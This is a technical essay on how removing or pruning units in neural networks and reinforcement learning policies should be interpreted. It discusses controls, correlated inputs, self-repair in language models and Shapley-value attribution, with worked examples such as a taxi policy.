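General damage can look like the loss of a specific skill. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this on a processor that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the type used in early Atari consoles, transistor by transistor, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

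| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, which doesn't affect the argument. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game stops if it needs an operation that no longer works. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from the second row that the chip has some transistors for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong might also have stopped a fourth game, if one had been tested.

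The experiment's results may also depend on how the transistors were disabled. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. Leaving it permanently off might have stopped different games.

The method works better in an earlier thought experiment from *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and picks out those with faulty video. Their damage overlaps at the video card, so she correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, though she still doesn't know how the computer works. Her conclusion is sounder than calling something "a Donkey Kong transistor" because the card's function is to display video, whereas no transistor has the function of running Donkey Kong.

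*From Action to Cognition* defends studies of brain damage on similar grounds, arguing that their main contribution has been to identify the components of mental functions rather than to assign each function to a specialised place. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which takes up the processor study, sets a higher standard, that an account of a circuit should preserve both its output and how it computes that output. A change in task completion gives little evidence of how a circuit computes its output.

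In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders by keeping and recombining the most successful designs. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. When they cut one connection at a time, the most damaging cut was to a loop from neuron 0 back to itself. But removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including the loop, did little harm.

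Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input neuron excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, the agent chooses "no action" too often and stops defending itself. Cutting the connection from the input neuron as well restores normal play, because nothing then drives neuron 0 too high. Cutting the loop alone did reduce task completion, but the loop only restrained a neuron that the agent could do without, and contributed nothing the agent needed for aiming or dodging.

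Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that experimenters should test combinations of removals, and they use Shapley values to estimate how much each part contributes. Jonas and Kording recommend isolating a single operation, for example by having the processor repeat the same sum. Isolating an operation is easier with a policy than with a brain. For example, Storm can start the taxi next to its passenger with a full tank, so that it only has to pick up and deliver the passenger.

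The processor study gives more reason for caution about hidden units than about inputs. A transistor or hidden unit has meaning only through its connections, while the fuel input carries the fuel level by design. For an input, only the way the policy uses it remains uncertain.

### Controls that narrow the explanation

If removing any 20 units ruins a policy, the 20 that an experimenter picked aren't special. A fair control removes random units that match the chosen ones in number, layer and typical activity, since silencing very active units disturbs a network more. It also repeats this with different random groups. If the chosen group were no different from 19 random groups, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most harm.

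*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) applies the idea to a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many units. To remove direction $u$ (of length 1) from the activations $h$, the experimenter subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\, u .$$

In a language model, removing the direction that separates words like "the" from words with more content hurt performance 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. This is strong evidence that the choice of direction matters. But a network's activations often vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others, so removing a random direction may remove hardly anything. A stricter control would remove a direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along the original one.

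A second task that should survive the removal helps test whether the damage is specific. If removing the supposed fuel units also stops the taxi from reaching a nearby passenger with a full tank, the damage probably isn't specific to fuel. The second task must have room to get worse, and its result must not depend on passing the first. Even a test that meets both conditions isn't conclusive. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that the double dissociation, in which two removals each damage a different task, classically rests on the contested assumption that the system consists of separate modules.

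Testing on a second task can mislead, as it did in Tanwar and Atanasova's experiment on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to provide the reward for its training. In models trained to prefer harmless answers, they silenced the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points on harmlessness tests and rose slightly on helpfulness tests. They did the reverse in models trained to prefer helpful answers, and concluded that each group of neurons promotes its own objective and often suppresses the other.

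Their results on individual helpfulness tests suggest a simpler explanation. In these two, the model chooses between two answers, so guessing would give 50%:

| Helpfulness test | Harmless models, before and after | Helpful models, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 17.8% → 35.4% | 87.4% → 69.0% |
| LLMBar, misleading neighbours | 74.3% → 62.3% | 23.5% → 31.1% |

All four results move towards 50%, as one would expect if silencing the neurons only made the models' choices more random. General damage of this kind would improve the score of a model that does worse than guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova compared their neurons with randomly chosen ones and found that theirs had more influence. But they had picked the most active neurons, and random neurons are usually less active. Equally active neurons with no special link to harmlessness would be a better control.

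Restoring the pruned unit's true value in every state should bring back the original success rate exactly. If it doesn't, the code has changed something else. Restoring the value in only some states is more informative. For example, the experimenter could give the pruned taxi its true fuel reading only when next to the gas station. If the taxi then completes both jobs, the readings elsewhere weren't necessary.

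Replacing an input with a false but meaningful value allows an even sharper test, because the experimenter can predict what the policy will do, not just that it will fail. If the taxi uses the destination inputs to steer, it should drive to a false destination when shown one. Storm can compute the probability that the taxi arrives there with the passenger still on board. General damage to the policy would rarely send the taxi to that exact place.

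Gross ran a test of this kind on the bridge policy to check whether it neglects maintenance near the end of the 20 years, since failures after that don't count. When Gross always gave the policy a year from the last budget cycle, the probability of a bridge failure rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. Gross adds that the other budget cycles gave the same result as the baseline. If this means that Gross also gave the policy years from those cycles, it is a good control, because it rules out the possibility that every wrong year makes failure more likely.

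### When inputs carry overlapping information

When two features normally change together, replacing only one of them can produce combinations that otherwise never occur, such as a taxi just leaving the gas station with an empty tank. Part of the fall in task completion may then come from the contradiction.

Covert and colleagues favour a replacement that respects the other features. Instead of drawing a value from all situations, the experimenter draws it from situations in which the other features have the same values:

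$$v \sim p(f_i) \quad \text{(marginal)}, \qquad v \sim p(f_i \mid f_{-i}) \quad \text{(conditional)},$$

where $f_{-i}$ stands for all features except $f_i$. They argue that only the conditional version is consistent with the rules of probability.

For a policy, though, the two versions measure different things. On the taxi's first job, the route is always the same, so the taxi's position and the on-board flag largely determine how much fuel is left. A conditional draw would nearly always return the true fuel level, and the taxi would finish the job. This result would correctly show that the fuel level adds almost no information to the other inputs. But the network may still calculate its actions from the fuel input, and fail if it receives a zero there. To find out which inputs a particular network uses, the experimenter has to break the link between them and accept some unusual combinations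 of values.

The second problem is that training doesn't determine how a network divides its weights between two inputs that carry the same information. Suppose a trading policy scores "buy" by adding up its weighted buying and selling prices, and both prices always equal $p$. The three networks below then behave identically until one input is cut:

| Weights on buying and selling price | Intact score | Selling price cut | Buying price cut |
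|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | $p$ | $0.5p$ | $0.5p$ |
| 1 and 0 | $p$ | $p$ | $0$ |
| 3 and −2 | $p$ | $3p$ | $-2p$ |

Cutting the selling price has no effect on the second network but triples the third network's score. Cutting the buying price reverses the third network's score. The random starting weights alone may determine which of these networks training produces. A fall in task completion can therefore result from the particular network rather than the task, and experimenters need to prune several independently trained policies to tell the difference.

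Cutting correlated inputs one at a time at least shows which cut caused which fall. Cutting them in groups makes it hard to tell which input was responsible, a problem doctors also face with stroke patients, whose damage often covers neighbouring brain areas. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tested this with simulations in which the researchers chose in advance which areas mattered. Methods that examined one area at a time identified several areas as responsible even when only one was, and they made the worst errors where damage to different areas tended to occur together. The taxi test that removed the fuel level, one destination coordinate and the job count at once has the same weakness.

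Correlation also makes it easy to mistake a unit that represents a feature for one that is needed to produce it. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's network, the loop on neuron 0 was essential to the intact agent's play, although it carried no information about the aliens.

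Even when a unit both represents a feature and is necessary for the task, removing it doesn't show that the policy benefits from having a specialised unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) makes this point about image classifiers: silencing a selective unit removes everything it contributes, not just its selectivity. The paper describes an experiment that instead penalised selectivity during training to see whether networks do worse without it. The same method could show whether a taxi policy can learn the task without dedicated fuel units, but it couldn't show what the original network used, because it trains a new one.

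## What does an unchanged result prove?

Gross and Spieker's taxi finished both jobs with probability 1, whether or not its network received the x coordinate of the passenger's pick-up point. So the policy can do the task with that coordinate set to zero, if nothing else changes. But the network may still use the coordinate, and the taxi might fail if it lost the y coordinate as well.

*How Do You Act?* gives two possible explanations when removing units does no harm. Either the silenced units contribute nothing to the task, or other units carry the same information. At least four other explanations are possible, because a change inside the network affects task completion only if it changes a score, that changes a decision, and the decision changes the outcome.

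| Why completion stayed the same | Test |
|---|---|
| The network doesn't use the feature | Feed the input every possible value in every reachable state and compare the action scores |
| The chosen action still has the highest score | Compare the gap between the top two scores before and after |
| The new actions are equally good | Compute how much each changed decision lowers the chance of success |
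| The measured property doesn't need the feature | Check a stricter property |
| Another unit carries the same information | Remove both |
| Later layers compensate | Hold the later units at their original activations and repeat the removal |

Pruning can change the scores a lot without changing the chosen action. Suppose the policy scores continuing to drive at 5 and refueling at 2, and pruning changes these scores to 3.1 and 3. The taxi still continues to drive, but another small disturbance could now reverse the decision. If the policy sampled between these two actions using softmax, the probability of continuing to drive would fall from 95% to 52%.

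Changed actions can also be harmless. On an open grid, a taxi has six shortest routes to a point two squares north and two squares east, so pruning could change several of its moves without using more fuel. The losses $\ell_s$, which measure the harm of each changed decision, can show whether the changes were harmless. If the intact policy is optimal in every state that the pruned one reaches, no loss can be negative, so an unchanged completion probability means that every changed decision was harmless. If the intact policy is not optimal in all of those states, harmful and helpful changes may cancel out.

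### Measurements that miss the damage

A policy can become unsafe while its average reward stays high. In *Safety Aware Neural Pruning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023) took a policy trained on Cartpole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, and set 95% of its weights to zero without retraining it. The pruned policy still averaged at least 195 points out of 200. The researchers then searched for safety violations and found 37 episodes in which the policy broke limits on the cart's position, the cart's momentum or the pole's angle.

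To repair the policy, Gangopadhyay and colleagues traced each failure back to the last state from which the original policy could still have avoided it. They compared the original and pruned networks' actions in that state and restored the original weights that most affected the difference. Restoring about 0.4% of the weights removed all 37 failures and left 94.6% of the weights at zero. The repaired policy may still have failures that the search missed. The researchers also don't report how many failures the original network had, so some of the 37 may have existed before pruning.

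Comparing actions on recorded episodes can be just as misleading. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a robot policy that received no readings of the arm's position. On recorded demonstrations, its error was between 0.93 and 1.03 times that of the full policy. But when it controlled the arm, it succeeded in only 18.2% of episodes in one group of tasks and 2.0% in another. Each mistake changed the position the robot had to act from next, which doesn't happen in a recording because every step follows the demonstrator's movements. For the same reason, a pruned taxi policy needs a newly built chain.

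### Spare capacity in policies

Research on shrinking policies shows that many tasks need far fewer weights than researchers usually give a network. In *PoPS*, Livne and Cohen (2020) trained a large policy, then pruned a copy while training it to imitate the original. They counted the connections that survived in each layer, built a smaller network of about that size, and trained it to imitate the original too. They repeated this until the network stopped shrinking. For comparison, they gradually pruned the smallest weights while the agent continued to learn by trial and error.

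| Task | Original parameters | Smallest *PoPS* network | Weights left at the last success with ordinary pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 100,000 | 249 | 50% |
| Lunar Lander | 9,000 | 66 | 90% |
| Pong | 1.6 million | 15,000 | 80% |
| Pacman | 1.6 million | 4,000 | 11% |

A network with 66 parameters can land the spacecraft in Lunar Lander, but the ordinary pruning method failed once it had removed 20% of the original network's weights. The number of weights a task needs is therefore a poor guide to how many a particular trained policy can lose. Livne and Cohen attribute the ordinary method's failures to unstable learning after pruning, so the missing weights may not be the only cause.

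Pruning during training can even produce better policies. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, trained agents on Atari games and removed the smallest weights between 20% and 80% of the way through training. If $u$ is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed and $s_F$ the final share of zero weights, the share at that moment is

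$$s = s_F\bigl(1-(1-u)^3\bigr).$$

When the final sparsity (the share of weights that are zero) is 95%, about 83% of the weights are already zero halfway through the pruning period. In networks three times the usual width, pruning to 90% or 95% sparsity improved performance by 33% over the same network without pruning. At 99% sparsity, performance was about the same as without pruning.

These gains seem to depend on removing weights while the network learns, so they don't mean that an experimenter could delete 95% of a finished policy's weights without harm. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues took the final pattern of connections, reset the surviving weights to their starting values and trained the sparse network again, it did worse than both the gradually pruned network and the unpruned one. The gradually pruned networks also had fewer nearly inactive units and more stable reward estimates.

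Tolerance to pruning also depends on more than the task. Ivanov, Larionov and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, pruned policies that move simulated bodies during training. Policies for most tasks tolerated 98% sparsity, but those for HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged body runs, tolerated only 80%. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, HalfCheetah was the most tolerant of three tasks, with performance maintained up to about 70% sparsity. The two studies used different learning algorithms, and the second also trained its policies to resist disturbed observations.

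Work on robots in 2026 found spare capacity mainly in the parts that process language. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed half of the language layers from a robot policy and fine-tuned the rest. The pruned policy succeeded in 98.3% of simulated episodes, compared with 95.0% for the full network with the same fine-tuning budget. With only two language layers left, it still succeeded in 95.1%. Removing half of the vision layers instead lowered success to 83.9%, although these layers held only 3.6% of the parameters.

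Sun and colleagues suspect that the tests, which use short and formulaic instructions, require little understanding of language. They also tested a second policy on a real robot that sorted parcels. In one setup, the full network succeeded on 38 of 60 grasps and the network with half its language layers succeeded on 39, a difference far too small to be meaningful. In another setup, a version that kept only two of its 18 language layers dropped from 66.7% success under normal light to 35% under green light, though the 35% is based on only 20 grasps.

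*SPAR* (2026) notes that pruned robot policies may still succeed less often after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and adds a round of reinforcement learning to restore performance. Most of these studies also changed the remaining weights during or after pruning, so they don't show which parts the original policies used.

### When later layers compensate

In language models, removing one part often does less harm than its contribution would suggest. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a seven-billion-parameter model prompts that required a fact, such as which sport a player plays. They then replaced the output of one attention layer, which passes information between words, with that layer's output from another prompt. For middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the preferred answer's score.

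Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. Other layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly silences units, so it hadn't learned to compensate by being trained with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a part as unimportant just because removing it does little harm.

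Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Repair was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so removing the head improved the prediction. Possibly 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation, because removing a head often makes the total activation smaller and the rescaling then amplifies what is left.

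Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair involves no new response. Some units always subtract part of an earlier unit's signal, and when that signal disappears, so does the subtraction. Suppose an earlier unit adds 3 to the correct answer's score and a later one subtracts half of that. The net contribution is 1.5, so removing the earlier unit lowers the score by 1.5 instead of 3. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, self-repair is 1.5, although no other unit has taken over the removed unit's work.

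To test this, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal that helps four language models judge whether a statement is true. At $\lambda=1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer separates true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. They modelled a later unit's contribution as

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda ,$$

where a negative $\gamma$ means that the unit opposes the signal. Of 81 units or directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These proportions may not hold for whole networks, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units with weights linked to words for truth and falsity. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports corrections between layers during ordinary use, without any removal.

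Other units seem to act as backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model that reads that Mary and John went to a store, then completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the three main attention heads for this task reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

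They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit in every measurement of single units in the intact network. They therefore measure each candidate's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network. The score fell to 40% when they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was detecting more than general disruption.

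No comparable demonstration appears to exist in a reinforcement learning policy, though few researchers seem to have looked for one. Layer normalisation may have played this role in the policies that Meyes and colleagues tested. *Episodically adapted network-based controllers* (2025) reports that a network still performed its task after losing some of its parts, using a slightly worse strategy. But those parts were separate controllers, not the hidden units of an ordinary neural policy.

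A policy can also recover from the effects of pruning over several steps, not just within a single forward pass. If pruning makes the taxi miss a turn, the next observation contains its new position, and the network may steer it back. To distinguish this from compensation by later layers, an experimenter can feed the intact and pruned networks the same recorded states. If the later units respond differently and keep the scores close to their original values, the network is compensating internally. If the actions differ but the taxi still arrives, the policy may be correcting its course at later steps.

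### Removing two units together

If either of two units is enough for the task, removing them one at a time does not reduce task completion. Suppose the network at the fork has two identical lamp units, $u_1 = u_2 = \mathrm{relu}(L)$. The right door's score is their sum, and the left door's score is always 0.5. When the lamp shows 1, the right door scores 2 with both units, 1 with either unit alone, and 0 with neither. The agent finishes with probability 1 after losing one unit, but 0.474 after losing both.

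Raising the left door's score to 1.5 makes both units necessary:

| Active units | Left door scores 0.5 | Left door scores 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only $u_1$ | 1 | 0.474 |
| Only $u_2$ | 1 | 0.474 |
| Neither | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the loss between the units by the same averaging that SHAP uses to divide the credit for a probe's prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the completion probability when only the units in $S$ are active. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average amount by which unit $i$ raises $v$, over all orders in which the units could join the network. With the left door at 0.5, whichever unit joins first raises the probability by 0.526, and the other adds nothing:

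$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.526+0)=0.263 .$$

With the left door at 1.5, the first unit adds nothing and the second adds 0.526, so the Shapley values are again 0.263 each. They correctly divide the loss in half, but they don't distinguish two interchangeable units from two that are both necessary. The interaction between the units does:

$$I = v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing).$$

It is −0.526 when either unit is enough and +0.526 when both are necessary. A study that reports Shapley values should therefore also report single and joint removals.

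Two inputs can substitute for each other in the same way. In *Let It Be Simple*, removing the written instruction made success collapse to 8.8%, but only in the group of tasks where every scene looked the same. In the other groups, the scene could show which task to do. Removing either the instruction or the distinctive parts of the scene might do little harm there, but if both were removed, the robot would have to guess the task.

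In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used joint removal to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's network stores planned moves in 59 groups of hidden units, called path channels. They erased what these channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recalculate their activations from the current observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels.

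Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, or about 1.1 points per channel. Erasing the other 22 reduced it by a further 16.3 points, or about 0.7 per channel. If a few surviving channels could compensate for the erased ones, the later removals should have lowered the solve rate more per channel than the earlier ones. The results show little sign of such large-scale redundancy, although some pairs of channels may still be interchangeable.

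A group may need to be large before removing it shows any damage. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested how much language models benefit from seeing a sequence of words repeated. Removing the five attention heads most clearly involved reduced the benefit by between 3.6% and 63.7%, depending on the model. In one model, removing a connected group of 443 heads reduced it by 97.1%, while removing a control group of the same size reduced it by 2.9%.

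Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The taxi's ten inputs have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ subsets, which would take about an hour and a half to test at COOL-MC's 2022 speed. The sepsis policy's 47 inputs have about $1.4\times10^{14}$ subsets, which would take more than four million years at one second each. An experimenter can instead sample random orders of the units and average each unit's contribution. With 1,000 orders, the standard error of each average is at most about 0.03, because each contribution to a probability lies between −1 and 1.

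### From evolved agents to Space Invaders

Researchers developed this kind of analysis on small networks that controlled simulated agents. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), Aharonov, Segev and colleagues silenced many combinations of neurons in evolved networks. They then fitted a contribution value for each neuron to best predict the agent's performance after multiple removals. The predictions were significantly better than those based on removing one neuron at a time.

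Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) used Shapley values instead of fitted ones in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. Shapley values follow from a few explicit rules, including that interchangeable units receive equal values, a unit that never makes a difference receives zero, and the values add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every unit removed.

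Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) applied the method to their 19-neuron network for Space Invaders. Its neurons alone have 524,288 possible combinations. In that network, an input connection drives the neuron for "no action", and a loop restrains it. To simplify, let normal play be worth 1 and play without the loop 0, and suppose that cutting the input connection, with or without the loop, leaves play normal. The Shapley values are then

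$$\phi_{\text{loop}}=\tfrac12(0+1)=\tfrac12, \qquad \phi_{\text{input}}=\tfrac12(-1+0)=-\tfrac12 .$$

The two values add up to zero because the agent plays as well with both connections cut as with both intact. Cutting only the loop would suggest that it is essential, while cutting only the input connection would suggest that it does nothing.

### Shapley values for features

For the features of a reinforcement learning agent, the difficulty is to define what a policy does when it lacks some of them. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, average the original policy's choices over all the states that the agent might be in, given the features it still has. If $s_C$ contains the known features of state $s$, the reduced policy is

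$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(a\mid s').$$

$p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)$ is how often the original policy is in state $s'$ when the known features have the values $s_C$. If the original policy sent a taxi at a crossroads north in 70% of the situations that match the known features and east in the rest, the reduced policy goes north with probability 0.7.

This definition, like the conditional replacement that Covert and colleagues favour, measures the information a feature adds to the other features, not how the network's weights use it.

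The definition causes two problems in tasks with many steps. When the destination is unknown, a taxi may head for one place on one step and another on the next, because the reduced policy draws each action separately. The taxi may also reach a combination of known features that never occurred under the original policy. The formula then gives no action, so the experimenter has to choose a rule for such cases.

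Beechey and colleagues apply the reduced policy either only in the state they want to explain or throughout the episode. A feature can matter little in the first case and a lot in the second if the agent needs it later. They measure expected return, and criticise earlier studies that calculated Shapley values for the network's estimate of future reward, since a feature can change this estimate without changing what the agent achieves. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), by the same researchers, separates a feature's influence on behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

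### Why removal can help

Removing a unit can improve a policy if the unit was pushing it towards worse decisions. Training doesn't eliminate every such unit, partly because it may reward something other than finishing the task. The taxi, for example, receives a penalty for nearly every step. A unit that makes it skip a visit to the gas station could reduce the penalties on most trips but leave the taxi without fuel on a few. Silencing this unit might lower the average return but raise the completion probability.

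Pruning can also make a policy less sensitive to errors in its observations. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* proves that the loss from errors of size $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times $\tilde L\varepsilon$, where $\tilde L$ is a product of terms that measure the size of each layer's weights. Setting weights to zero can't increase $\tilde L$. In the paper's experiments, policies pruned during training to the best levels had 1.1 to 1.6 times the returns of unpruned policies when observations were disturbed.

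However, a smaller upper bound on the possible harm doesn't guarantee less actual harm, despite the paper's title. In the fuel detector $\mathrm{relu}(f-2)-\mathrm{relu}(f-3)$, the two neurons cancel each other's changes above three units of fuel, which covers most fuel levels, so a small error in the reading has no effect there. Silencing the second neuron improves the worst-case guarantee by lowering $\tilde L$ from 2 to 1, but the output in that range now changes by one for every unit of error.

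To find out why removing a unit helped, an experimenter can look at the states where $\ell_s$ is negative, meaning the pruned policy chose better than the intact one. If these states are all near the gas station, for instance, the removed unit probably interfered with refueling.
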